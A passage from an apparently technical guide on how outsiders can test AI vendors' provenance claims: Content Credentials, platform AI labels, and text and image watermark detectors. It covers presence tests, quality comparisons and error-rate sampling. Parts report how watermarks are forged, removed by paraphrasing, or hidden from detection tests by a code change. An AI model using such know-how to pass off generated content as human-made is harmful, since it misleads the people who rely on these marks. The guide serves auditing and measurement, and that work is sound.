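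A listed product can sign something it shouldn't, as Nikon's Z6 III camera did in 2025. On 27 August, Nikon released an update that let the camera attach Content Credentials to photographs. Within days, the photographer Adam Horshack found a flaw that let him get a valid credential for a picture taken with a different, uncertified camera. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes how he later got the Z6 III to sign an entirely AI-generated image of a pug flying an aeroplane.

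Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service. It then told customers that it would invalidate every certificate issued so far, and that the credentials on their images "are no longer valid and cannot be used as proof of provenance". But existing users could keep signing images as long as they did not connect their cameras to Nikon's cloud service. The common validators also did not check for revocation by default. When Horshack forced the check, his images correctly failed validation.

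In April 2026, Golaszewski and colleagues reported that Adobe's validator still accepted the signature on one of Horshack's AI images after news coverage of the problem. A second validator rejected it, but neither flagged the revocation.

C2PA made the online check for revoked certificates optional because the query can show an observer which file someone is examining. Golaszewski and colleagues reply that validators could instead download whole lists of revoked certificates, which would protect privacy better. C2PA forbids vendors' signing software from using such lists, partly because they can be large.

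Even a validator that checks for revoked certificates will accept some files signed with one, because under C2PA's rules a signature remains valid if a trusted time stamp places it before the revocation. This protects files that honest photographers signed before then, but forgeries from the same period also pass unless the issuer backdates the revocation. The same would apply if somebody misused an AI vendor's signing key to label a genuine photograph as AI-generated. An outsider checking an important file should therefore turn on the revocation check and also look up whether the signer has announced any problems.

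### Testing a vendor's claim

The claim to test might be "every image our products export carries a Content Credential". The tester needs ordinary accounts with the vendor and a plan for covering its products:

1. List every route by which a file can leave the vendor's system: each product, subscription plan, file format, the programming interface and each way of saving.
2. Generate several files by each route. Keep the originals untouched, and record the date, model and account type.
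3. Validate the originals with two independent tools, with the revocation check switched on. Count a file as a success only if the manifest is trusted, names the vendor and records AI generation.
4. Feed some files that already carry credentials into the vendor's editing tools. The EU Code of Practice commits signatories to retain existing metadata marks in such cases, as far as this is technically feasible.
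5. Make copies of the originals and put them through common changes, such as resizing, format conversion, screenshots, and upload to and download from social platforms. Validate each copy again.
6. Report separately how many files had a credential at export, how many kept it after each change, and how many a platform labelled.

Covering many routes is better than generating hundreds of files through one route, because whether a credential is missing tends to depend on the route. Repeats still help catch occasional failures. If all 30 files from one route carry a credential, the true failure rate could still be almost 10% (at 95% confidence).

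The result of a metadata check can depend on how the file was downloaded, as with videos from OpenAI's app Sora. When OpenAI launched Sora 2 in 2025, it stated that all Sora videos embed C2PA metadata. *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test of this claim with the Verify website and the command-line tool. Videos downloaded without a visible watermark, an option on the $200-a-month plan, had the metadata, but videos with the watermark, the only option for most users, did not. The test contradicts OpenAI's claim about all Sora videos, but it does not show the dishonesty alleged in the title, since a software fault could have the same effect.

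Other testers got different results. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) found a credential on its Sora clip, but did not report which plan it had used. It also reported that the version of Sora for software developers attached neither a visible watermark nor a credential. The Decoder found that Sora's download button preserved the credential, but right-clicking and choosing "Save as" did not. An outsider who had tried only the download button might have concluded that OpenAI's statement was true.

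### What social platforms keep and show

Most people see AI images and videos on social platforms, so journalists and researchers have tested what happens to credentials there. The Washington Post posted its Sora clip to eight platforms in October 2025, and all of them removed the credential. Only YouTube disclosed that the clip was not real, in a description that viewers had to click to open.

Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran a larger test the same month with 516 posts of AI images and videos. It repeated the test in March 2026 with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI, and reported on it in *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) made 17 images and videos with ten AI tools in September 2026, posted them from a new account and checked for labels after 24 hours.

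| Test | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | One Sora video, eight platforms | No platform kept the credential; one disclosed the video's origin |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts, five platforms | 169 labelled (33%) |
| Indicator, March 2026 | Over 200 images and videos, five platforms | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about a third, Instagram 14% |
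| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 59 uploads, four platforms | 36 labelled (61%): Instagram 14 of 17, YouTube 5 of 8, TikTok 10 of 17, X 7 of 17 |

Labelling has probably improved. Instagram labelled only 15 of Indicator's 105 posts in March, but in September it labelled all five files that Rijsbosch and colleagues had made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Five files is a small sample, however, and results can also get worse. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* reports that YouTube labelled all of the OpenAI material in March, but YouTube missed the one OpenAI video in the September test. That video came from OpenAI's developer interface, which may explain the difference.

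The results by tool suggest that credentials make platforms more likely to label a file. Platforms labelled 28 of the 38 uploads with a verifiable Content Credential (74%), 6 of the 14 with only simpler metadata, and 2 of the 7 from Luma, a tool whose files had a visible watermark but no machine-readable mark. The credential may not account for the whole difference, because the tools differ in other ways and some platforms recognise files from their own company's tools.

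IPTC attributes many of the failures in March to differences in the kind of metadata each platform reads. Meta's AI tool recorded AI generation in an ordinary metadata field, which Instagram read but LinkedIn did not. LinkedIn read C2PA manifests, which Instagram seemed to ignore. Pinterest read both, but recognised only OpenAI's manifests because Google's were more complex. A vendor could therefore attach a correct credential to every file and still find that platforms label few of them. IPTC recommends that vendors use both kinds of metadata.

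A post can carry an AI label even if its file has lost the original credential. Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their posts again where the platforms allowed it and found that most of the original metadata was gone. The remaining signals were mainly those that OpenAI's and Google's own checking tools can find. TikTok consistently added a new credential to record its own AI label, and YouTube did so for some files. Someone who runs a validator on a TikTok video may therefore find a statement signed by TikTok about a file that OpenAI or Google generated.

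Labels don't always come from metadata. YouTube introduced an internal detection system in May 2026, which could be why it labelled the Luma video. None of these upload tests included ordinary photographs or camera footage, so they don't measure the false-positive rate of the platforms' labels. Repeat tests should include such files.

### Recovering lost metadata

A vendor can keep a copy of each manifest in an online repository and embed a watermark in the image that carries an identifier for it. If a platform removes the metadata, a tool can read the identifier from the watermark and fetch the manifest. A fingerprint also lets a tool find the manifest, but without changing the image. The vendor stores a compact description of how the image looks, and the tool searches for the closest match. The EU Code of Practice includes fingerprinting and logging as optional measures.

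The outsider can check the signature on a recovered manifest as usual, which confirms that the vendor signed the manifest for some file. The evidence that the manifest belongs to the file at hand is weaker. A platform that compresses an image changes its bytes, so the hash in the manifest no longer matches. C2PA requires the validator to report this mismatch because it can't distinguish a changed file from a lookup that found the wrong manifest.

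When a watermark or fingerprint links a file to its manifest, that link can be wrong. *Media Integrity and Authentication* considers robust watermarks reliable for pointing to Content Credentials, but only where security does not depend on the information. It says that moving a watermark from one image to another is difficult but not impossible. A fingerprint search may return a picture that only looks similar. The outsider can compare the file with the thumbnail in the recovered manifest, if it has one. A clear difference is a reason to investigate, but a good match does not rule out small edits.

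Recovery also brings back some dependence on the vendor. Somebody has to run the repository, and reading the watermark usually requires the vendor's detector. If the lookup finds nothing, an outsider cannot tell whether the watermark was too damaged to read, the vendor never stored a manifest in the repository, or its operator withheld it. The Code of Practice addresses part of this problem by requiring signatories to make their detection systems work together by 2 February 2027, for instance through a publicly readable signpost in the content that names the right detector. Even with the signpost, the outsider would still rely on the vendor for the result.

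## What can be tested without the vendor's detector

Text copied from a chat window has no file metadata, so a watermark is usually the only mark to look for. Finding it in a particular passage requires the key, but an outsider who can send prompts to a model may be able to tell without the key whether the model adds a watermark.

### Finding a watermark with repeated prompts

In the green–red scheme and in SynthID-Text, the last few tokens affect which words get a boost, but earlier text does not. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues turned this property into a statistical test in *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024).

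Suppose a tester asks a model to complete "I bought 3333" with a random word from a list of four fruits. A model without a watermark may prefer plums, but it should prefer them about as strongly after 7777. A watermarked model may choose plums often after 3333 and rarely after 7777, and do the same when the sentence starts with "I ate". The test looks for this pattern:

1. The tester finds a list of fruits from which the model does not always pick the same one.
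2. The tester combines ten sentence openings with nine digits and sends each of the 90 prompts 100 times.
3. For each prompt, the tester takes the share p of answers that name the most common fruit and converts it to log(p/(1 − p)).
4. The tester subtracts the median for each sentence opening and flags values that are unusually high or low (more than 1.96 estimated standard deviations away).
5. The tester counts the flags for each digit. The test statistic is the difference between the highest and lowest counts, so it is large if one digit shifts the choice after nearly every opening and another never does.
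6. The tester shuffles the 90 values 10,000 times. The p-value is, in essence, the share of shuffles that produce a statistic at least as large.

Gloaguen and colleagues estimate that 8,100 queries cost $2.43 at OpenAI's November 2024 prices for GPT-4o. On seven open models without a watermark, the test gave a false alarm in at most 5% of runs at the 5% significance level. It found most green–red watermarks in all or nearly all runs, but it found one weak watermark on Llama2-13B in only 54% of runs and missed two of the eight watermark settings on Qwen2-7B every time.

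Some watermarks choose words with a fixed list of secret numbers and start each answer at a random place in the list. A tester can check for this kind by counting the different answers to a repeated prompt. With 256 possible starting places, a model can give at most 256 different answers to the same prompt. In 1,000 tries, a tester would expect about 251 different answers, whereas an unmarked model asked for a long enough story would give nearly 1,000. This test cost about $0.28.

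### Results on Gemini and other commercial models

In 2024, Gloaguen and colleagues tested GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.0 Pro and found no evidence of a watermark in any of them. *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark* (Jovanović, Gloaguen and Vechev, 2024) reports the same for the Gemini 1.5 API. This agrees with Google's statement at the time that only the Gemini app and website used the watermark. The researchers did not test the app or website, which were unsuitable for sending thousands of similar prompts.

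The test did detect SynthID-Text on a local copy of the open model Gemma-7B with the watermark switched on, with a median p-value of 0.000 over 100 runs. The number of repeated digits had to match the watermark's context length exactly, because SynthID-Text leaves a choice unmarked if the same context has occurred before. So the Gemini results support Google's statement about where the watermark was absent in 2024, but nobody in these studies tested a Gemini product that was supposed to have it.

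### A 2026 test on Claude

Desyatirikov tried the published test on Claude Fable 5.1, whose vendor, Anthropic, claims a watermark, and found nothing in ten configurations. One possible reason is the rule about repeated contexts. In Google's public code, the record of earlier contexts starts empty, so digits that the model copies from the prompt count as new. Desyatirikov changed this code on an open model so that the record included contexts from the prompt. The model still watermarked its text, but the test gave the same result as on an unmarked model, because the choice it measured came right after copied digits, which no longer counted as new. A vendor might make this change to avoid marking text that a user supplied. It is unknown whether Anthropic has done so.

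Attempts to avoid this problem produced false alarms. When the prompt asked for "twelve copies of digit 3" in words, even an unmarked open model preferred certain fruits with certain digits. A third design gave correct results on the open model but a positive result on Claude Haiku 4.5 in September 2026, when Anthropic still listed that model as unmarked. So a test that works on an open model can fail on a commercial one.

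The final design shows Claude a 40-digit number with spaces between the digits and asks it to write the number without spaces, then name a fruit. Claude therefore has to write the context itself instead of copying it. Only the last digit varies. The table shows the difference in the most common fruit's share between the last digit that raised it most and the one that lowered it most, after adjusting for sentence openings.

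| Model | Month of test (2026) | Listed as watermarked | Spread in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | September | Yes | 57 |
| Sonnet 5 | September | No | 12 |
| Sonnet 5 | November | Yes | 47 |
| Haiku 4.5 | September | No | 7 |
| Haiku 4.5 | November | Yes | 13 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | November | Yes | 48 |
| Haiku 5.5 | November | Yes | 39 |

The September figures alone don't establish that a model is watermarked, because a large spread can come from a model's ordinary biases. Qwen3-8B, an unmarked open model, later showed a spread of 59 points under the same design. The change in Sonnet 5 is better evidence. Its spread quadrupled after Anthropic listed it as watermarked, and the digits that shifted its choices were largely the same as for Fable (a correlation of 0.86), as would happen if the two models had the same key. Sonnet 5 also refused no requests, whereas Fable had refused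 44%.

The Sonnet 5 result was inconclusive under the rules set beforehand, and nobody has explained why Haiku 4.5 barely changed. Comparing a model before and after marking is more informative than comparing it with related models, but it may be too late to do this with Claude. Anthropic planned to mark all its older models by 2 December 2026, so a new comparison would need answers saved before the marking.

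### What a presence test leaves open

A presence test combines thousands of answers to prompts designed to expose the watermark, while a detector usually has to judge one ordinary passage. A watermark could be obvious across 8,100 answers and still be too weak to find in a 200-token email. The presence test therefore doesn't measure the detection rate, nor does it measure the false-positive rate of the vendor's detector, which depends on the detector's threshold and how it handles human writing. A vendor can still report a false result even if its model adds a working watermark.

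A negative result is also hard to interpret. In Desyatirikov's simulations, the test found a weak version of SynthID-Text, with a single tournament round, in only 13% of trials, even with 1,000 answers per prompt. With two rounds, ten answers per prompt were enough to find the watermark every time. The tester cannot know in advance which case applies to a commercial model, and more queries may not help.

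### How textGrain works

A published algorithm lets outsiders study a watermark's design without sending the vendor any prompts. OpenAI has published a technical report on textGrain and says it plans to release the technology as open source.

textGrain replaces the model's probabilities for the next token with one of several adjusted sets. As a simple example, suppose the model would write "big" with a probability of 60% and "large" with 40%. The system could create one set with 80% and 20%, and another with 40% and 60%. The two sets average out to the original 60% and 40%. The key selects one of them, and the model then makes a fresh random choice from that set. The same prompt can therefore still lead to different answers, which is not the case under Gumbel-max.

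Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee describe the procedure more formally. The system sorts the vocabulary into groups and gives every combination of group and set a pseudorandom score. It then shifts probability towards combinations with high scores, within a limit on how much randomness the text may lose. The measure of randomness is entropy, H, which is zero when only one token is possible and grows as the choice becomes more open. If p is the original distribution and q₁ to qₘ are the m adjusted sets, the rule is

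H(p) − average of H(q₁), …, H(qₘ) ≤ βH(p)

The parameter β is the largest share of the entropy that the watermark may use up, so at β = 0 there is no watermark. In the example with "big" and "large", the original entropy is 0.97 bits and the two sets average 0.85 bits, so the watermark uses about 13%. With a limit of 10%, the system would have to choose sets that are closer together.

The detector looks up the score of each token's group in the set the key selected. It converts each score to a number Y and adds up −ln(1 − Y) over the passage. If the text was written without the key, Y is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the sum for 200 scored tokens averages 200 and exceeds about 234 only 1% of the time. An outsider can check this calculation but can't see which threshold OpenAI's detector uses.

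### What the outside analysis shows about textGrain's detector

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee trace textGrain's lower tolerance for editing, described earlier, partly to its small, fixed number of adjusted sets. They constructed another scheme that loses the same amount of entropy but is detectable in cases where textGrain is not, so preserving variety does not require giving up this much detectability. More sets would help textGrain but require more computation for every token.

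According to the paper's formula, the evidence in a text is proportional to its length times the square of the share of positions that still carry the watermark. If editing halves that share, a detector needs roughly four times as much text for the same evidence. Raising β also strengthens the evidence, until the predictability of the text becomes the limiting factor.

With a fixed number of sets, which is textGrain's default, OpenAI's method of adding up scores works in long texts under essentially every condition in which any test on these scores could. But as texts get longer, its share of missed texts falls more slowly than the best possible rate. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee propose a different detector that uses the same token scores and achieves the best rate. So a low detection rate may partly reflect the choice of detector, which OpenAI could improve without changing how its models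 write. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee did not test OpenAI's live detector.

### Why results on public code may not apply to the live service

A vendor can use a published algorithm and still choose many of the details. For Claude, Anthropic has not disclosed the context length, the number of keys or how often they change, or how the system treats repeated contexts. Desyatirikov's one-line code change to the treatment of repeated contexts was enough to hide a working watermark from the presence test.

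The settings also affect the detection rate. In *On Google's SynthID-Text LLM Watermarking System*, Omidi, Dong and Wang (2026) proved that as tournament rounds are added, a detector that takes a plain average first improves and then worsens, until it flags watermarked text no more often than unmarked text. The trained detector's detection rate rises and then levels off. Omidi and colleagues cite the original SynthID-Text result of 85% detection for 400-token passages at a 1% false-positive rate, with 30 rounds and the trained detector on Gemma-7B. At the same length and false-positive rate, Nemecek and colleagues detected less than 60% with the plain average on newer models.

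Security results depend on the settings as well. Jovanović and colleagues measured how often an attacker could produce good text that falsely passed as watermarked. The attack succeeded over 80% of the time against older green–red schemes. That rate fell to 15% with a longer context, to 9% with the tournament added, and to 4% with the rule about repeated contexts. But the longer context also made the watermark easier to remove, and rewriting removed SynthID-Text from more than 90% of the texts they tried. A shorter context would probably allow more forgeries and fewer removals, so an outsider who doesn't know the context length can't tell which risk is greater in the live product.

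Outsiders can still use public code to try out a test before running it on a commercial model, and to show that a vendor's claim is possible. If the claim fails under every reasonable setting, they have good reason to ask the vendor which setting makes it true.

### Comparing quality with the watermark on and off

OpenAI says on its help page that text watermarks do not reduce quality. In its tests of the Astra model, benchmark scores with and without the watermark differed by no more than they usually do between runs, and watermarking did not change the rate of thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. The page gives no figures for either result.

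Outsiders can check this claim on the live model. OpenAI's API customers can switch the watermark on for a single project and choose which models it applies to, so a tester can send the same prompts to the same model with and without the watermark. Anthropic offers no such switch for Claude.

A fair comparison could work as follows:

1. Decide in advance how large a loss would matter, for example a fall of two percentage points in the share of correct programs. Fix the model, settings, prompts and scoring rules too.
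2. Set up three projects that are identical except that one has the watermark on. The difference between the two unmarked projects shows how much results vary by chance.
3. Run a presence test on a marked and an unmarked project. If the switch has no visible effect, a finding of "no loss of quality" may only mean that the watermark was inactive.
4. Send the same prompts to all three projects in random order over the same days, so that a model update or a busy period affects them equally.
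5. Score the answers without knowing which project they came from. Programs can be run against automatic tests, and human raters can compare pieces of writing.
6. Record the length and speed of the answers, and how much repeated answers to the same prompt differ from each other.

Variety is especially worth testing because textGrain uses up some of the model's randomness. OpenAI chose textGrain partly for greater control over the balance between detectability and variety. A watermark could make 50 suggested titles for a novel more alike without making any single answer worse.

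Detecting a small drop in quality takes a large test. If the model solves 80% of programming problems without the watermark, the tester needs about 6,500 independent answers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 78%. With 400 answers in each group, the margin of error for the difference would be about 5.5 points. Many different problems are better than a few repeated ones, because the watermark leaves probabilities unchanged only on average across keys. Under a single key, it may help or harm the answers to a particular prompt every time.

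The tester should calculate the difference for each problem and then a confidence interval for the average difference. An average drop of half a point, with a margin of error of one point, would support OpenAI's claim under the two-point rule. The same drop with a four-point margin would not, even though neither result is statistically significant. The conclusion would apply only to the API on the test dates, since ChatGPT may use a different watermark strength.

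Customers who switch the watermark on do not get access to OpenAI's text detector. The saved answers are still useful for later tests, because the tester knows which ones should carry the watermark.

Pairs of marked and unmarked texts could also be used to train an independent detector. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Watermark Detection in Black-Box Settings*, designed one for an auditor who can switch a watermark on and off but has no key. They trained a small language model on such pairs, then compared each new text with 16 fresh examples of each kind. On Llama-3.1-8B, the method detected 98% of texts with a green–red watermark and wrongly flagged 2% of unmarked ones. For SynthID-Text, it detected about 87% and wrongly flagged 7% of unmarked ones, but 21.5% when the texts were of a type it had not been trained on. The researchers did not test textGrain.

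These error rates are too high for judging a single essay, but such a detector could still show whether OpenAI's switch changes the text. Given 400 new answers, half of them marked, random guessing would usually classify between 180 and 220 correctly. Classifying 240 correctly would be strong evidence that the switch changes the text, provided that the same method can't also tell the two unmarked projects apart.

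## Measuring error rates through the vendor's detector

An outsider who can submit content to a vendor's detector can measure both of its error rates without the secret key. This requires a large set of items whose origin the outsider knows and the vendor does not. Anyone can submit images, audio files and PDFs to OpenAI's public checking service, but only approved institutions can query its text detector.

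### A test protocol

The steps below use the earlier textGrain claim about 200-token psychology passages as an example (at least 75% detection, at most 1% false positives).

1. State the minimum detection rate, the maximum false-positive rate, and the products, lengths, languages and subjects they apply to. Choose the sample sizes, and decide which results would support or contradict each number.
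2. Decide which items to exclude, for example answers shorter than 200 tokens, and what to do if the model refuses a prompt.
3. Generate the positives (content that should carry the mark) through ordinary customer accounts, so that the vendor has no reason to treat them differently.
4. Collect the negatives from three sources: human work from before the vendor's watermark existed, output from other vendors' models, and recent human work that resembles the positives in subject, length and style.
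5. Give both groups the same formatting, file type and range of lengths, and remove metadata that could reveal an item's origin.
6. Ask a colleague to number the items at random and keep the list of origins. Publish a hash of the plan and of this list before the first query, so that others can later check that neither has changed.
7. Submit the items in random order over several weeks, and submit about one in twenty a second time.
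8. Save every response, including refusals, error messages and "uncertain".
9. Match the responses with the list of origins and carry out the planned analysis. Report each product, language and kind of content separately as well as the total.

Dropping refused prompts from only one group can distort a comparison. In their experiment on open models, Nemecek and colleagues dropped a prompt from every group if any version of the model refused it or returned an empty answer, which removed four of 500 prompts on one model. A minimum length can also exclude most of a category. Fewer than one in a hundred of Gemma's code answers reached 200 tokens, so a 200-token minimum would have left almost no code to test.

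Testing every combination of conditions at full size is impractical. For textGrain, three products (ChatGPT, Codex and the API), three lengths, five subjects and 24 languages make 1,080 combinations, which would require 540,000 texts at 500 each. A tester can run full-size tests on a few combinations and spread a smaller random sample over the rest, which would still reveal a product or language in which the detector finds almost nothing.

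Each source of negatives can expose a different fault. Output from other vendors shows whether the detector wrongly flags machine writing in general, or text with a SynthID watermark that uses another company's key. Old human work is the least likely to contain AI output, but it may differ from what people write now, so the tester should also commission new work and watch it being written. Human text that the vendor's model has edited is neither a positive nor a negative. It deserves a separate test because, as Nemecek and colleagues point out, few error rates have been published for such mixed text.

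The vendor will usually know who is running the test, because access to a text detector requires approval, but it must not learn the origin of each item. Signatories to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* commit to deleting submitted content immediately after the check. Outsiders can't verify the deletion, so a second test needs mostly new items. Signatories also commit to providing, on request, a digitally signed result with a hash of the item and the time of the check. A tester who saves these can later prove what result the detector returned.

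The repeated items show whether the detector is stable. With an unchanged key and threshold, the same text should get the same answer. If it doesn't, the vendor may have changed the detector during the test, and the results from before and after the change need separate analysis. Repeats don't count towards the sample size.

How the tester counts "uncertain" answers can decide the result. Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, generated 30 texts with a public implementation of SynthID-Text. The detector recognised six and returned "uncertain" for the other 24, so its detection rate was either 20% or 100%, depending on how the "uncertain" answers were counted. For positives, the safest rule is to count every response other than "watermarked" as a miss. For negatives, the tester should report the share of "uncertain" answers next to the false-positive rate,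 because a teacher might treat "uncertain" as grounds for suspicion.

### A small test of OpenAI's image detector

In *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, Ali (2026) tested OpenAI's public checker for the SynthID watermark in images. The negatives were 200 photographs uploaded to Flickr between 2004 and early 2014. The positives were 200 images posted on X in the week after OpenAI launched its GPT-Image-2 model on 21 April 2026. The checker flagged none of the photographs and 36 of the AI images.

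The checker found nothing in the 145 images posted before 25 April but flagged 36 of the 55 posted from that day on. OpenAI had apparently started adding the watermark around then, more than three weeks before it announced this on 19 May. The 36 flagged images, 18% of the total, therefore do not give a detection rate. A tester who uses dated material as negatives should choose material from well before the watermark's official launch.

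The later figure of 36 out of 55 (65%) is also an unreliable measure of the detection rate, because some of the images may have been older than their posts or made with another tool, and X may have damaged the watermark in others. X had removed the metadata, so Ali could not confirm where any image came from. Testers can avoid this problem by generating the images that the detector should flag themselves.

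The test was also slow. OpenAI offered no programming interface for the checker and limited the number of requests, so 400 images took about four days. At that pace, 3,000 images would take a month, and 300,000 would take more than eight years. OpenAI now offers an interface for images, audio and PDFs, and researchers and newsrooms can apply for higher limits.

### How many samples a claim needs

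If a detector's true false-positive rate is f, the chance that it flags none of n independent negatives is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so f ≈ 3/n

| Claimed maximum false-positive rate | Independent negatives needed, if the detector flags none |
|---|---|
| 1% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |

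By this rule, Ali's 200 clean photographs show that the rate is below about 1.5%. Ali gives 1.83% because that calculation uses a more cautious two-sided interval. Neither figure is low enough to confirm a 1% claim. According to Ali, Google has evaluated a partner version of its image watermark at a much stricter level, a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

Requiring a clean result is hard on a good detector. If the true rate is 0.5%, half the claimed maximum, the detector still has only a 22% chance of flagging none of 300 negatives. A larger sample can allow for a few errors. With 1,000 negatives and a claimed maximum of 1%, the tester could use these rules:

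- four or fewer false positives support the claim;
- 16 or more contradict it;
- anything from five to 15 leaves it open.

A vendor that sets its threshold to reach exactly 1%, as OpenAI's target suggests, should expect about ten false positives in such a test. That result would probably not settle whether the claim is true, but it would rule out a rate as high as 3%.

The detection rate needs fewer samples because it is not close to zero. OpenAI measured 69.0% for Spanish with a set of 500 prompts. If these gave 500 independent results, the margin of error at 95% confidence is

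1.96 × √(0.69 × 0.31 / 500) ≈ 0.041

or about four percentage points either way, so the true rate probably lies between 65% and 73%. Halving the margin would take four times as many texts. For the psychology claim, with its 75% minimum, at least 392 detections out of 500 would support the claim and 358 or fewer would contradict it. If the true rate is 80%, as OpenAI reports, the test has about an 83% chance of supporting the claim.

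Testing many groups separately produces some failures by chance. A tester who checks 24 languages at the 5% level should expect about one to fail even if the vendor's claim is true for all of them. A language that fails needs a second test with new texts.

Outsiders could find problems sooner if the detector reported a p-value for each text instead of only a verdict. About 10% of the negatives should have a p-value below 0.1, and about 5% should have one below 0.05. A few hundred texts would be enough to spot a clear excess. But this check can't replace the 300,000 samples needed to support a claimed false positive rate of one in 100,000, because p-values that are accurate at ordinary scores may still be wrong at extreme ones.

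### Why 500 texts can count for fewer

The calculations above assume that each item provides new information. Ten answers to the same prompt provide less information than ten answers to different prompts, because they share a subject and often whole phrases. If the subject leaves little choice of words, the detector may miss all ten.

Statisticians account for this with an effective sample size. If n texts come from groups of m texts each, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group, then

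effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose a tester gets ten answers to each of 50 prompts, and the correlation between results for the same prompt is 0.2. The 500 texts provide about as much information as 179 independent ones, and the margin of error around 69% grows from four percentage points to almost seven. The simplest remedy is to use one answer per prompt and one passage per document or author. If that isn't possible, the tester can calculate a rate for each prompt and treat the prompts as the sample.

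Tamim and Khan's SynthID-Text test shows how far the number of paraphrases can differ from the number of original texts. After paraphrasing, 58 of 59 versions no longer carried a detectable mark, but all 59 came from the only six texts the detector had recognised before paraphrasing. They used the prompt as their main unit of analysis and did not count identical files from reruns as new samples.

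OpenAI's language test has a similar limitation, because all 24 languages used the same 500 prompts. This is a fair way to compare Spanish with Romanian, but if the prompts are unusually easy or hard, all 24 rates will be too high or too low together.

Repeated phrases cause the same trouble among negatives. Many Python files begin with the same licence notice. Under a fixed key, the notice gets the same score in every file, so it shifts all the results in the same direction. A thousand such files may give the right error rate for files with this notice, but they provide little evidence about the rate for other text or under the vendor's next key.

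### Error rates that depend on the key

A detector's theoretical false-positive rate is usually an average over all the keys the vendor could have drawn, but the vendor applies one key to a huge number of texts. Dao, Wu and colleagues illustrate the difference in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (2026). Suppose 90% of possible keys never flag human text and the other 10% wrongly flag a tenth of it. The average rate is 1%, but a vendor that draws one of the bad keys wrongly flags 10% of human text.

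To find out how often this happens, they tested seven text and three image watermark detectors, including two for SynthID-Text. They drew 1,000 random keys for each detector and measured each key's false-positive rate on 12 text collections or eight image collections, with up to 10,000 items in each. For text, they used the first 1,000 tokens of every document. They aimed for a false-positive rate of 1% and called a key bad if its rate exceeded 1.5%. With 10,000 items, a key with a true rate of 1% has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding 1.5% by luck.

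With the green–red scheme, the average error rate over all keys never exceeded 0.9%, yet on one collection 14.7% of the keys were bad. The tested version chooses the green list from a single preceding token, and words like "the" precede a large share of all English text. If a key puts common nouns on the green list after "the", it raises the score of almost every human text. Longer contexts recur less often, so in a simplified version of the scheme, using four preceding tokens instead of one reduced the share of bad keys from 11.8% to zero on web pages. On Python code, where long phrases do recur, the share fell from 8.1% to 1.6%.

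The table gives the results for OpenAI's textGrain and for the trained detector that Google distributes for SynthID-Text, at a target of 1%.

| Unmarked text | SynthID-Text, average false-positive rate | textGrain, average false-positive rate | textGrain, share of bad keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 1.1% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Wikipedia | 0.4% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Scientific papers | 2.0% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
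| Company emails | 10.7% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| European Parliament proceedings | 20.4% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Court documents | 20.8% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Python code | 34.1% | 1.0% | 4.4% |

SynthID-Text's high false positive rates come from the threshold, not from unlucky keys. No formula gives the trained detector's scores on unmarked text, so Dao and colleagues set each key's threshold on a sample of 10,000 web pages. These thresholds worked on other web pages, but all 1,000 keys were bad on code. The plain-average detector for the same watermark does have a formula for its scores on unmarked text, and its average false positive rate stayed at about 1% on every collection. It detected 97.8% of marked 1,000-token texts, compared with 100% for the trained detector.

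A threshold set on one sample can also go out of date. The researchers set thresholds on web pages from a single year between 2013 and 2025 and tested them on pages from later years. The trained SynthID-Text detector deteriorated fastest, while textGrain and the plain-average detector hardly changed.

Image watermarks had similar problems. For Stable Signature, which builds the mark into an image generator, up to 11.9% of keys were bad. Tree-Ring hides a pattern in the random noise from which an image starts. After the researchers set its thresholds on ordinary photographs, almost none of its keys were bad on such photographs, but 40.1% were bad on chest X-rays.

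The 34% figure does not show that Google's or Anthropic's live detector wrongly flags a third of human-written code. Dao and colleagues suspect that a version of the trained detector is in use but could not confirm it, and either vendor may set its threshold on a broader mix of text. They also had to rebuild textGrain's detector from OpenAI's technical report. The textGrain results are fairly reassuring. No key was bad on web pages or Wikipedia, though some exceeded twice the target rate on other collections. A vendor can avoid such keys by testing each one before using it.

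Dao and colleagues also propose a stricter threshold. If the average false-positive rate over all keys is at most *t*, the share of keys with a rate above *a* cannot exceed *t*/*a*. To ensure that no more than 0.5% of keys have a rate above 0.5%, the vendor can therefore set *t* to 0.005 × 0.005, or one in 40,000. With this threshold, Dao and colleagues found no bad keys in any of the detectors to which the method applies. Detection of 1,000-token texts stayed at 99.9% for textGrain and fell from 97.8% to 93.4% for SynthID-Text with the plain average. The loss was greater on shorter texts. The method needs a theoretical p-value, so it does not work for the trained SynthID-Text detector.

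An outsider who tests the live detector measures the error rate for the key the vendor uses. The result applies only to the kinds of text in the test, and only until the vendor changes the key or threshold. The negative examples should therefore include code, legal documents and emails, and the tester should ask the vendor which texts it used to set the threshold.

The false-positive rate also depends on how many keys the detector checks. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (Phan, Dang and colleagues, 2026) recommends that vendors report the rate for all active keys together. A vendor that changes its key regularly has to keep checking the old ones to recognise older texts. With ten independent keys and a 1% false-positive rate for each, the chance that at least one flags a human text is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or almost 10%.

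### Conditions to vary under the EU Code

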